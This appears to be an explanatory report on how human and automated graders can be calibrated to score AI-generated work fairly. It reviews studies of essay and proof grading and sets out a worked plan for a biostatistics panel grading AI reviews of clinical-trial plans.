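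Judging soundness by polish can work on human responses but fail on AI ones. Suppose polish and soundness have a correlation of 0.6 in students' work. Scripts two standard deviations above average in polish will then be, on average, 1.2 standard deviations above average in soundness, so a grader who looks only at polish will still do fairly well. If an AI model's scripts are equally polished but only average in soundness, the same grader will overrate them by 1.2 standard deviations. Few graders look only at polish, but anyone who gives it some weight will make a smaller version of this error.

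### GRE graders and 2,000 AI essays

There is very little direct evidence on whether this happens to trained graders. The best comes from *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment* (Zhong, Hao and colleagues, 2024), in which ten AI models each wrote 100 essays on each of two GRE questions. Professional GRE graders scored them from 0 to 6, without knowing that AI had written any of them. ETS's automated scoring program, e-rater, also scored every essay. The table gives average scores for four of the ten models.

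| Model | Human graders | e-rater | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.78 | 5.08 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 4.17 | 4.96 | 0.79 |
| Llama 1 (13B) | 1.82 | 4.04 | 2.22 |

ETS's scoring program, e-rater, gave higher scores than the graders did for all ten models. Hao (2026), who directs research at ETS and worked on the study, explains in *AI-assisted Writing* that ETS trained e-rater on human essays, in which good grammar and organisation usually accompany good reasoning. AI essays can have good grammar and organisation without good reasoning, which inflates their scores. E-rater is therefore an example of a grader whose training on human work didn't transfer to AI output.

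Its measurements, converted from logarithms, suggest that a typical GPT-4o essay had about 12 sections of 44 words each, while essays that people wrote for the GRE in 2021 had about eight sections of 73 words. GPT-4o made more points than people did but developed each one less. It also made fewer errors in grammar, usage and punctuation.

The human graders had presumably also learned their standard from human essays, but they seem to have applied it to AI essays much better than e-rater did. They gave 78% of the Llama 1 essays a 2 or lower, while e-rater gave about the same share a 4 or higher. Zhong and colleagues say the graders recognised "shallow meanings" in essays whose language was nearly faultless.

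That is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the graders' scores were right. Zhong and colleagues call these scores more accurate than e-rater's without comparing either set with an independent consensus. If the GPT-4o essays deserved 4.2 on average, the human graders were also about half a point too generous. The study doesn't report how often two graders agreed. The graders also don't appear to have scored any human essays alongside the AI ones, which would have shown whether they applied the same standard to both.

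The scores were also bunched together, with 82.5% of the Llama 3 essays getting a 4. Graders may have been overusing the middle of the scale, or the essays may have been that similar, since essays by one model on one question tend to resemble each other more than people's essays do. When a model writes a hundred very similar essays, one misjudgement can affect all hundred scores.

The type of fault also matters. Shallow reasoning runs through a whole essay, so a grader has many chances to notice it. The false proof about primes has one bad sentence, and a grader who reads past it will find nothing else wrong. GRE graders' success with shallow essays is therefore weak evidence of how well graders would find an isolated error in a proof, a contract or a financial model.

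### Early experiments with machine-written text

Two experiments from 2021 examined how examples and comparisons affect people's judgements of machine-written text. Both used now-obsolete models, so their findings are mainly of historical interest.

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) recruited people through Mechanical Turk. Each person read five stories, news articles or recipes and guessed whether a person or GPT-3 had written each one. Some received no training and the rest received one of three short lessons, with 390 people in each group.

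| Training before the task | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Written advice on what to look for | 52% |
| Three practice texts, each followed by the answer and an explanation | 55% |
| The same three texts, each paired with one from the other source | 53% |

Only the practice texts produced a statistically significant improvement, and it was too small to be of much use. But they changed what people paid attention to. In samples of 150 explanations, the share of comments about content rose from 25% to 50%, while the share about form, such as spelling and style, fell from 47% to 33%. People also became more confident, calling about 65% of their guesses definite after training, compared with about half without it. Confidence rose about three times as much as accuracy, much as clinical examiners' confidence has sometimes risen after workshops that didn't improve their scoring.

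Clark and colleagues tested whether people could identify the author, which differs from grading because someone can recognise a machine's story without knowing how good it is. Their participants also weren't experts and saw only three examples. The change in attention is still relevant to anchors, because a grader who attends to content is more likely to find a serious error than one who attends to spelling.

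The second experiment, *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021), did collect ratings. It used 200 writing prompts, each with a human story and one by GPT-2, a weaker predecessor of GPT-3. Some online workers rated only human stories, some rated only GPT-2's, and some rated one of each, shown side by side. Three English teachers rated all the human stories and, a week later, all of GPT-2's. The table shows average ratings, from 1 to 5, for how relevant a story was to its prompt.

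| Who rated the stories | Human stories | GPT-2 stories | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who saw one kind | 3.46 to 3.71 | 3.44 | 0.02 to 0.27 |
| Workers who saw both kinds side by side | 3.49 | 2.70 | 0.79 |
| English teachers | 3.82 | 2.54 | 1.28 |

GPT-2's stories often wandered away from the prompt, but workers who saw only those stories hardly marked them down, perhaps because they adjusted their idea of a normal story to the ones they were reading. When workers could compare a machine story with a human one, their ratings moved towards the teachers'. This is the best evidence in favour of human anchors, although the human stories came without scores or explanations.

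The comparison worked partly because the human stories were plainly better. If graders now compare an excellent AI report with an ordinary human one, the contrast could push the AI report's score too high. A human anchor is useful here only if graders know what score it earned and why.

The teachers could tell good stories from bad without a direct comparison, but they found GPT-2's harder to rate. Their average time per story rose from 70 seconds to 87, and they said they had to recalibrate their scale. All three said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard. They hadn't been told that a machine wrote the second set, so they spent time trying to understand what the writer of a strange passage had meant.

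All three teachers gave the same coherence rating to 25% of the human stories but only 13% of GPT-2's. For relevance, agreement rose from 16% to 26%, because many of GPT-2's stories were clearly off the subject. Karpinska and colleagues also had two of the teachers discuss the ratings on which they had disagreed most, and the two reached a consensus on 80% of the stories. The teachers thought a standard rubric would have helped. Experienced graders of student writing could evidently adapt to machine text, but they needed practice with it and rules for its peculiarities.

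### People who already know how AI writes

Many graders now use AI every day, so they may know its habits before anyone trains them. A more recent experiment suggests that this familiarity makes AI writing much easier to recognize. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people to judge whether articles were written by humans or AI, without training or feedback. Half the articles were by AI. Four people who rarely used AI for writing identified 57% of the AI articles but also labeled about half of the human ones as AI. Five people who often used it for writing did far better, and their majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles.

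The frequent users knew which words and sentence patterns AI models overuse, whereas the others tended to suspect any unusual word or neutral tone. Those who rarely used AI were nearly as confident as the experts, so a programme can't find people with this skill by asking them whether they have it.

Individual experts could still be badly wrong about an unfamiliar model. One expert identified between 87% and 100% of the AI articles in the first three rounds, which used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The same expert caught only five of 30 articles from OpenAI's newer o1-pro, and none of 30 after the researchers instructed o1-pro to write more like a human. This expert had treated informal writing as a sign of a human author. Another, who relied heavily on a mental list of AI words and had never used Claude, wrongly labeled 30% of the human articles as AI-written in the round that included Claude's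 articles.

Russell and colleagues didn't ask anyone to grade the articles, so their study doesn't show whether frequent users of AI are better at grading its work. They might be better because they know that fluent text can be empty, or they might just dislike the style. Neither that knowledge nor that dislike would help them notice a mathematical fact, such as that 21 has no prime factor of the form $4k+1$.

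### Polished proofs and automated graders

Ma and colleagues give the clearest examples of polished AI work misleading a grader, but their grader was an AI model, and people may not make the same mistakes. They had OpenAI's o3 score the proofs in ProofBench from 0 to 7, once with a reference solution and marking scheme and once with only the problem and the proof. They then read the 20 proofs whose two scores differed most, all by at least four points. Of these, 80% had a sophisticated presentation but contained a fundamental logical error. Without the reference material, o3 gave one proof 7 points and missed that a key inequality fails for some values. With the material, it detected the error and gave the proof 1 point.

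These were the most extreme cases, so the 80% doesn't measure how common such proofs are. But a broader comparison supports the same conclusion. On proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points, o3's scores averaged 1.7 points higher without the reference material than with it.

Even the best automated grader that Ma and colleagues built, ProofGrader, sometimes gave too much credit. They found three typical reasons when they read 50 of its worst errors:

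- The proof had the sections and lemmas that the marking scheme led the grader to expect, but its central claim was false.
- The grader treated a fatal gap as a missing explanation. In one case, a whole argument depended on a quantity never being negative, although it sometimes was.
- The proof set up an impressive framework, such as a special height function, without checking the conditions that make the framework valid.

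ProofGrader was also too harsh about as often as it was too generous. Some AI answers contain a failed attempt followed by a correct proof. Expert graders judged the final argument, whereas ProofGrader took off points for the abandoned attempt. Anchors from students' scripts may not show graders how to treat such an answer, because students usually cross out what they don't want graded. A panel could settle this by adding one AI answer to the anchors and a sentence to the rubric.

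Other results suggest that a good marking scheme may be more useful than examples of AI errors. Without a reference solution or marking scheme, o3's scores differed from the experts' by 1.68 points on average. A reference solution reduced this difference to 1.33, a marking scheme to 1.07, and the two together to 0.96. The marking scheme describes what earns points on that problem, so it directs attention to the steps that have to be true. Human graders might benefit less, because experts can often work out the important steps themselves.

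### Whether anchors from weak models mislead

AI models improve quickly, so a panel that chooses AI anchors has to consider how long they will stay useful. In ProofBench, ProofGrader's average error was 0.43 points on proofs by two small, weak models and 0.93 on proofs by the three strong ones in the main dataset. Ma and colleagues attribute the gap to the large share of the weak models' proofs, 70% to 72%, that earned no points. The gap is therefore not strong evidence that older models' work is poor preparation for grading newer models' work.

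Their figures support this. The weak models' proofs averaged about 0.85 points, so a grader who gave every one a 0 without reading it would be off by only that much on average. In the main dataset, the same grader would be off by about 2.4 points. Not every automated grader handled worthless proofs well, however.

| Automated grader | Average error, strong models' proofs | Average error, weak models' proofs |
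|---|---|---|
| ProofGrader, with both kinds of reference material | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| o3, with neither | 1.68 | 1.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with neither | 2.84 | 3.65 |
| GPT-4o, with neither | 3.00 | 3.93 |

Without a reference solution or marking scheme, the automated graders did slightly or considerably worse on the weak models' proofs. The two sets used different selections of problems, so small differences don't mean much. But some of these worthless proofs clearly fooled graders with nothing to check them against.

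All of this evidence is about automated graders, and none of it tests anchors. We can only infer that anchors from weak models would mislead people, but it is plausible because graders also learn from anchors and practice responses how often to expect an error. Suppose a suspicious-looking step appears in 80% of flawed proofs and 20% of valid ones. If 90% of an older model's proofs have flaws, a grader who fails every proof with a suspicious step will be right about 97% of the proofs they fail. If only 30% of a newer model's proofs have flaws, the same grader will be right about just 63% of the proofs they fail.

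Typical errors can disappear even without a new model. In the GDPval study of professional work, more than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues eliminated them by changing the model's instructions, which also reduced the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors from 86% to 64%. An anchor that taught graders to look for black squares would then have been useless. One that taught them to check spreadsheet totals against the source data would have stayed useful for longer, because that check works regardless of who made the spreadsheet or what kind of mistake it contains.

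Human anchors don't become outdated in this way, but new ones are getting harder to find. Hao describes writing as increasingly a collaboration between people and AI, especially when it is unsupervised. Zhong and colleagues took their human essays from 2021, before tools like ChatGPT were available. A panel that collects reports today can't be sure they are human work unless it watched people write them.

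### Graders who recognise the author

The GRE graders and the English teachers didn't know they were grading machine-written text, but experts whom AI companies hire usually know or can guess. GDPval's graders compared unlabelled pieces of work, but Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that style may have revealed which model had produced a piece. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. The researchers removed model names from the files but didn't change the text.

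Removing obvious signs of AI writing probably wouldn't hide its origin from an experienced reader. In Russell and colleagues' experiment, the five frequent AI users, by majority vote, identified every AI article that had been paraphrased and every o1-pro article that the researchers had tried to make more human. Heavier rewriting might work better, but it could also change the quality that graders are supposed to judge.

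Graders who recognise AI work may treat it differently. A grader who expects hidden errors may check each line of an AI proof but skim a student's, and so find more of the AI's mistakes even if both made equally many. Another may assume that the AI got the arithmetic right. If most graders on a panel share a bias, the panel's agreement figures won't reveal it.

### The case for each kind of anchor

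The main argument for human anchors is that they hold people and machines to one standard. If graders learned what a 5 means from students' essays, an AI essay with a 5 should be as good as a student's 5. This is essential for comparing the two, as in GDPval or the attempts to award AI models olympiad medals. A separate set of AI anchors might gradually create a second scale, on which a 5 means "good for an AI".

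Using the same anchors for student and AI proofs doesn't guarantee that graders will be equally accurate on both. If graders overlook a tenth of the fatal errors in students' proofs and a third of those in AI proofs, the comparison will favour the AI, even though everyone trained on the same material and tried to apply the same rules.

AI anchors can show graders the kinds of error that good presentation hides. They can also settle new questions, such as how to score a correct proof that follows a false start, or a report that refers to a spreadsheet it doesn't include. The case for AI anchors is stronger when a project compares AI models only with each other, because it then matters less whether AI and human work are scored on the same scale.

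The main danger of AI anchors is that graders will learn to penalise the style instead of the error. Suppose a panel wants to warn graders about polished nonsense and chooses eight AI anchors, seven of them with low scores. Trainees will soon notice that responses with headings, smooth transitions and a confident conclusion usually score a 1 or a 2. They may then mark down a sound response with the same features, or a well-organised student essay. This would be as unfair as the opposite mistake, which human anchors encourage.

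A panel can reduce this danger by choosing AI anchors in pairs that look alike but have very different scores. For the theorem about primes, it could ask an AI model for a correct proof in the same polished style and show trainees both versions. Trainees could not tell the 7 from the 0 by layout or tone, so they would have to look at the claim about prime factors.

One way to make such pairs comes from research on automated graders. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, started with correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. For each new version, they picked a target score at random and planted errors that should reduce the solution to that score under the marking scheme. An error in a fundamental step lost more points, because later steps depended on it. Two experts gave the same score to 58% of the 48 flawed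 solutions and came within one point of each other on 85%.

When an error is planted in a proof, the panel knows exactly where it is, which it can't be sure of with a proof that an AI model got wrong by itself. The panel would still need to agree on a score. When Ospanov and colleagues had an AI model plant the errors, experts' scores were more than a point from the target score for about one solution in six. Planted errors may also be unlike the ones AI models make by themselves, so a panel should include some natural errors too.

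Neither side of this argument has been tested properly, but the most reasonable choice at present is to keep human anchors as the standard and add a smaller number of AI anchors. The same senior graders should score both kinds under the same rubric. If the project compares human work with AI output, every grader should train on both kinds of anchor, whichever kind of response they will grade. As with any change of anchors, the panel should check that graders still give old human responses the same scores.

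An experiment could show whether AI anchors help. Researchers would randomly assign graders to train on human anchors alone or on a set of the same size that mixes human and AI anchors. All the graders would then score the same responses, which would include sound and flawed work by both people and AI. If graders trained on the mixed set give lower scores than the other group only to flawed responses, they have learned to find the errors. If they also give lower scores to sound AI responses, they have learned to distrust the style.

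## A worked calibration plan for a panel grading AI output

Suppose a research institute wants to know how well AI models review plans for clinical trials. It gives four models the same 150 plans, all with serious flaws, and gets 600 reviews. Twelve biostatisticians grade them from 0 to 7. A review earns a 7 if it finds every serious flaw and suggests repairs that would work, and a 0 if it finds nothing useful. Reading a plan and one review of it takes an hour. Two of the biostatisticians grade each review, which makes 1,200 gradings, or 100 per grader. At 20 hours a week, that is five weeks' work.

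The calculations below assume that a grader's deviations from the consensus have a standard deviation of 1 point. The institute should replace this guess with the real figure after training.

| Step | Number | Panel's hours | Reason for the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range-finding | Pool of 112 reviews, 50 read in full | 220 | Finds rare scores and leaves room to discard ten |
| Anchors | 8 human, 4 AI | 36 | One human example of each score, plus two AI pairs |
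| Practice set | 6 | 72 | Covers borderline and unusual cases |
| Qualifying set | 10 | 90 | Stops most very inaccurate graders |
| Seeds | 12, each read by six graders | 72 | Checks the panel, not individuals |
| Mid-run session | 2 reviews that everyone scores | 48 | Settles disputes while half the work remains |
| Third readings | About 46 | 46 | Resolves gaps of three points or more |

These steps take about 580 hours, nearly half as long as the live grading.

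### From the pool to the qualifying set

The institute can produce AI reviews whenever it likes, without waiting for candidates to sit an exam. It has each of the four models review 24 other trial plans, which gives 96 reviews that won't appear in live grading. If one review in 20 deserves a 7, a random sample of 50 has a 28% chance of containing fewer than two 7s, compared with 4% for a sample of 96. The institute also asks 16 people, from master's students to experienced reviewers, to write one review each under supervision, so it knows that no AI helped them.

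One senior grader skims all 112 reviews for ten minutes each and picks 50 that seem to cover the whole scale. Three senior graders from among the 12 then read the 50 and score them separately before they meet. They need 40 agreed scores for the anchors, practice set, qualifying set and seeds.

The eight human anchors set the standard. The four AI anchors form two pairs, and the two anchors in each pair are similar in style but far apart in score. People wrote two of the six practice reviews, and AI wrote the other four. The qualifying set and the seeds contain only AI reviews because the panel will be grading AI reviews.

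Requiring exact matches would be harsh on an eight-point scale, so the other nine graders pass if they come within one point of the consensus on at least eight of the ten qualifying reviews. A grader with the assumed standard deviation of 1 point would pass about 86% of the time, and one with a standard deviation of 2 points about 10%. Even if all nine have a standard deviation of 1 point, there is a 74% chance that at least one will fail. The institute can't easily replace a biostatistician, so anyone who fails goes over the mistakes with a senior grader, who then acts as the second grader on that person's first ten live reviews. This adds no readings, since every review needs a second grader anyway.

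### Where seeding stops working

In one of ETS's examples, a programme made every tenth response a seed. At about that rate, each of the institute's graders would score ten seeds, and the standard error of a grader's mean deviation would be $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32 points. Only a shift of more than about 0.6 points would be distinguishable from chance, and the check would miss a shift of exactly that size half the time.

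For a 0.3-point shift to equal two standard errors, a grader would have to score

$$n = \left(\frac{2 \times 1}{0.3}\right)^2 \approx 44$$

seeds. At an hour each, that is more than a week's full-time work per grader and 528 hours for the panel. The senior graders would also have to agree scores for the extra seeds. Even then, the check would catch a 0.3-point shift only half the time. An 80% chance would take nearly 90 seeds, almost as many as the grader's live reviews. Large programmes can afford this method because a short answer takes a minute or two to grade, so 44 seeds might take an hour.

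### What 12 graders can do instead

The institute mainly wants to compare the models, so the first safeguard is to divide each model's reviews evenly among the graders. Each grader gets 25 reviews from each model, in random order and with no model names. A grader who is half a point too severe then lowers all four models' averages by the same amount. If the whole panel becomes stricter in week four, that also affects the models about equally. Random grading error adds only about 0.06 points of uncertainty to each model's average, because each average is based on 300 gradings.

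The second safeguard is to use the double grading that the institute is already paying for. Each of the 66 possible pairs of graders can share about nine reviews. Over the whole run, the average gap between a grader and their partners has a standard error of about 0.14 points. That is as precise as using 50 seeds, although it measures severity relative to colleagues instead of the consensus. By the halfway point the standard error is 0.20, so a supervisor can notice a grader who differs from their partners by about 0.4 points and read some of their work.

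If individual scores matter, the institute can also adjust them for each grader's severity. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) points out that this adjustment requires each grader to interpret the scale consistently, but doesn't require graders to give the same scores.

The plan keeps some seeds because double grading can't detect drift that the whole panel shares. The nine graders who didn't set the scores each grade eight seeds. The average of their 72 scores has a standard error of 0.12 points if their errors are independent, or 0.17 if errors on the same review have a correlation of 0.2. The institute could therefore notice if the panel as a whole were about a third of a point too strict or lenient.

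When two graders are three or more points apart, a third scores the review without seeing their scores, and the institute uses the middle score of the three. This should happen with about 8% of reviews. Lowering the threshold to two points would increase the third graders' work from 46 hours to about 173, mostly to settle ordinary differences of opinion.

Once each grader has scored about 50 reviews, the panel meets by video for two hours. Beforehand, everyone scores the same two reviews, chosen because their original graders disagreed on them. The panel rereads the relevant anchors, decides how the rubric applies and writes down each ruling with an example. If a ruling affects reviews already scored, someone has to go back to them.

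A smaller project can have everyone grade everything, but here it would take 7,200 hours for all 12 biostatisticians to grade all 600 reviews. For *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), three people separately scored five recorded sessions with a voice assistant, met to discuss their differences, and then each scored all 209 sessions in the study. They worked in different random orders and never saw the AI grader's scores. Their notes on interpretation were informal, which would make it hard for a fourth person to join later.

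### Adding a fifth model

Four months later, the institute wants to test a new model on the same 150 trial plans. It keeps all 12 anchors, since replacing them could change the standard. The senior graders read about 15 of the new model's reviews of the 24 spare plans and look for kinds of error that the anchors don't illustrate. For example, the new model might find every flaw but suggest repairs that would reveal to doctors which patients were getting the drug. The rubric already says that repairs have to work, so the panel can add one or two anchors to show how that rule applies here.

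If no existing rule covers the new error, the panel needs to work out what has gone wrong before it changes anything. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *APTER*, describe a routine from AI training in which experts who disagree with an automated grader decide whether the cause is a bad response, a mistake by the grader, a badly written rubric for that question or a fault in the general criteria. They change the general criteria only between training runs. The institute could likewise change its criteria only between rounds of grading.

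The panel also regrades a fixed set of 40 old reviews, ten chosen at random from each of the original models. Each review goes to two graders who haven't seen it before and don't know that it is old. This takes 80 hours on top of the 300 for the new reviews. For the whole set, the difference between the average of the two new scores and the average of the two old ones has a standard error of about 0.16 points.

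Suppose the old reviews averaged 4.6 the first time and average 4.2 now. The panel has probably become stricter. If the new model's reviews average 4.9, adding the 0.4 difference gives a best estimate of 5.3 on the original scale, and the institute should report the uncertainty in this adjustment. The adjustment applies to the average, not to individual scores. If most of the drop comes from one old model, the new anchors may have changed how much graders penalise a particular fault, and adding 0.4 to every model's average would be misleading.

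Two graders saw each of the 40 reviews in the first round, and two more see it each time the institute adds a model, so all 12 will have seen every review after five additions. Before then, the institute should bring in new graders or replace part of the set. If it replaces part of the set, the panel should grade the old and new parts together once to link them.

### Giving an automated grader the same anchors

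An AI model trained on the panel's anchors could score all 600 reviews overnight and provide a third opinion. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes the usual way to evaluate such a system, which is to treat it as another grader and require its users to demonstrate its agreement, severity and fairness.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* gave an AI model, Claude Fable 5.1, the same two scored essays and explanations that the human graders had studied. The researchers averaged the human and AI scores for their main results. They had good reason to add a second kind of grader, because the essays were on technical subjects such as gene editing and the human graders weren't necessarily experts. Averaging also reduces random error, but it can't remove an error that both the humans and the model learned from the examples.

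*I Code or AI Code* (Fong, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of kindergarten lessons in Hong Kong, used more shared material. Eight people learned a 7-point scale for rating teachers' interactions with children, scored two sets of five videos and got feedback on each. The researchers then gave GPT-5 the same manual and went through 16 transcripts with it, using the human raters' consolidated scores and notes. For half of the transcripts, the model scored first and saw the human scores afterwards.

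On 71 new lessons, the weighted kappa between the human graders and the AI was 0.68, which meets the usual standard for this scale. But their scores for the three main areas of teaching correlated at only 0.41, 0.12 and 0.20. Even after calibration, the AI scored emotional support 0.8 points lower than the human graders did.

Kappa can be high here because it apparently pools ten qualities with very different averages. Human graders gave an average of 7.0 for the absence of negativity and 2.4 for developing concepts. A grader who gave every lesson the human average for each quality, without watching any of them, would get a quadratic weighted kappa of about 0.8. A grader can therefore reach good agreement by learning which qualities usually score high, without being able to tell a good lesson from a bad one. The AI also saw only transcripts, and no number of scored examples could make up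 for missing the teacher's facial expressions and tone of voice.

Scored examples are better at correcting an automated grader's severity than at helping it notice differences in quality. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 AI models score 977 Brazilian essays on a 1,000-point scale. The models' correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but the most severe model averaged 219 points below the most lenient. Correcting for each model's average error on ten human-scored essays reduced the typical error from 191 points to 167, and using 100 essays reduced it only to 160. Newer models may well do better, but any such correction has the same limitation. It can remove an automated grader's generosity but can't make it notice differences it had missed, as *Who Drifted* (2026) also found.

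The institute could test its automated grader on the 28 agreed reviews that aren't anchors. *Project KALEIDOSCOPE* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Singapore's government technology agency built on this principle. It withholds an AI grader's scores unless they match human labels well enough. But the same three senior graders scored the anchors and the 28 test reviews. If they overlooked repairs that would reveal who was getting the drug, the automated grader could learn to overlook them too and still pass the test.

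Shared material may also produce agreement in other ways. Ospanov and colleagues found that the rubric affected how much AI graders of olympiad proofs agreed with each other more than it affected how much they agreed with people. An automated grader may also share weaknesses with the models it grades. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites research showing that AI models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), an AI grader scored AI-written feedback higher than human raters did, and teaching assistants' feedback lower. The institute should choose a grader from a developer whose models aren't in the comparison, though this may not remove the problem.

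A better test for a shared blind spot uses errors that the senior graders didn't help choose. An outside expert could plant one serious error in each of ten good reviews, including kinds of error that don't appear in any anchor. Two people and the automated grader would then score all ten. Suppose the people and the AI each miss three errors. If their misses were unrelated and the errors were equally hard to find, the chance of both missing the same three would be 1 in 120. If they miss the same three, the AI offers little protection against the panel's mistakes, even if their scores agree closely.

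The institute can also retrain an automated grader from scratch, which it can't do with people. It could have the model score all 600 reviews twice, once with the rubric and anchors and once with the rubric alone. The reviews whose scores change most would show what the model had learned from the anchors, and the senior graders could check whether they had meant to teach it that.

Given these limits, the AI's scores are more useful for choosing which reviews to reread than for averaging with the human scores. The institute should keep the AI's scores hidden until both human graders have scored a review. If the AI's score differs from both of theirs by three points or more, a senior grader rereads the review. The human graders may usually be right, but rereading will sometimes catch an error they both missed.

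An automated grader's scoring can also change suddenly when its developer updates it. In Sunkavalli's study, one new version scored essays 133 points lower than the previous version, equivalent to 0.9 points on the institute's scale. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions reliably detected four of five such changes, while the smallest needed about 100 essays. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends running a fixed set through the grader whenever its version or settings change, and pausing if reliability falls.

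Checking against fresh human scores takes much more time. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a service that has people label about 300 short texts every week to check its automated graders. At an hour per review, 300 would take the institute's whole panel more than a week.

### What to publish

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard for what AI developers should report when they test whether models have dangerous chemical or biological knowledge. Its development included consulting 23 experts from government, universities, AI companies and other organisations. Most of its grading criteria would suit any project in which experts score AI output. The criteria have two levels, a minimum and full credit. For example, a developer meets the minimum by saying whether agreement between graders was high,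 and gets full credit by giving a suitable statistic.

STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test. A developer could get full credit for publishing a low agreement figure, or for describing graders who had never seen an anchor, so the institute should add the results of its own calibration.

| Subject | What STREAM asks for | What the institute should add |
|---|---|---|
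| Rubric | Who wrote it, their qualifications and any checks on it | Each ruling with its date, and how many reviews the senior graders couldn't agree on |
| Example | A question and answer, and whether they are typical | One anchor with its score and annotation |
| Graders | Their number, qualifications, affiliations, recruitment and any training | The pass mark, and how many passed first time |
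| Grading | The instructions, blinding, graders per response and how the project settled disagreements | How it assigned reviews, and the panel's mean signed deviation on the seeds |
| Agreement | A suitable statistic | Separate figures for each model and part of the scale, and the spread of graders' severity |
| Automated grader | The model, any changes to it, a sample prompt, and its agreement with people or another automated grader | Whether it saw the panel's anchors, and how it did on the planted errors |
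| Results | Average or maximum scores, with their uncertainty | Old and new scores for the regraded set each time a model joins |

The institute shouldn't publish all its anchors, since developers could train models on them. When a report leaves out dangerous information, STREAM has the developer show the withheld material to an independent third party, and the report includes a statement from that party. This would also work for the anchors. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government, asks evaluators to state what a test is for and what could have made its results wrong.

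Small details of scoring can change the conclusion drawn from a test. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, describe a virology test on which OpenAI's o1 and o3 models both scored 59% when they had to pick one correct answer. When they had to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Someone who saw only the first result would have concluded that o3, the newer model, was no better at the task.

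Reed and colleagues, who also worked on STREAM, checked three companies' reports against it. The reports date from spring 2025, before the standard existed. For 16 of the 23 criteria the researchers counted, at least one report met the standard at least partly. No report met the other seven, and none gave an example question from its tests. Most of the missing information would have taken little effort to provide. The institute's additions would also take little effort if it records them as it works. Working out afterwards who had passed the qualifying test or when the panel had made a ruling would be much harder.
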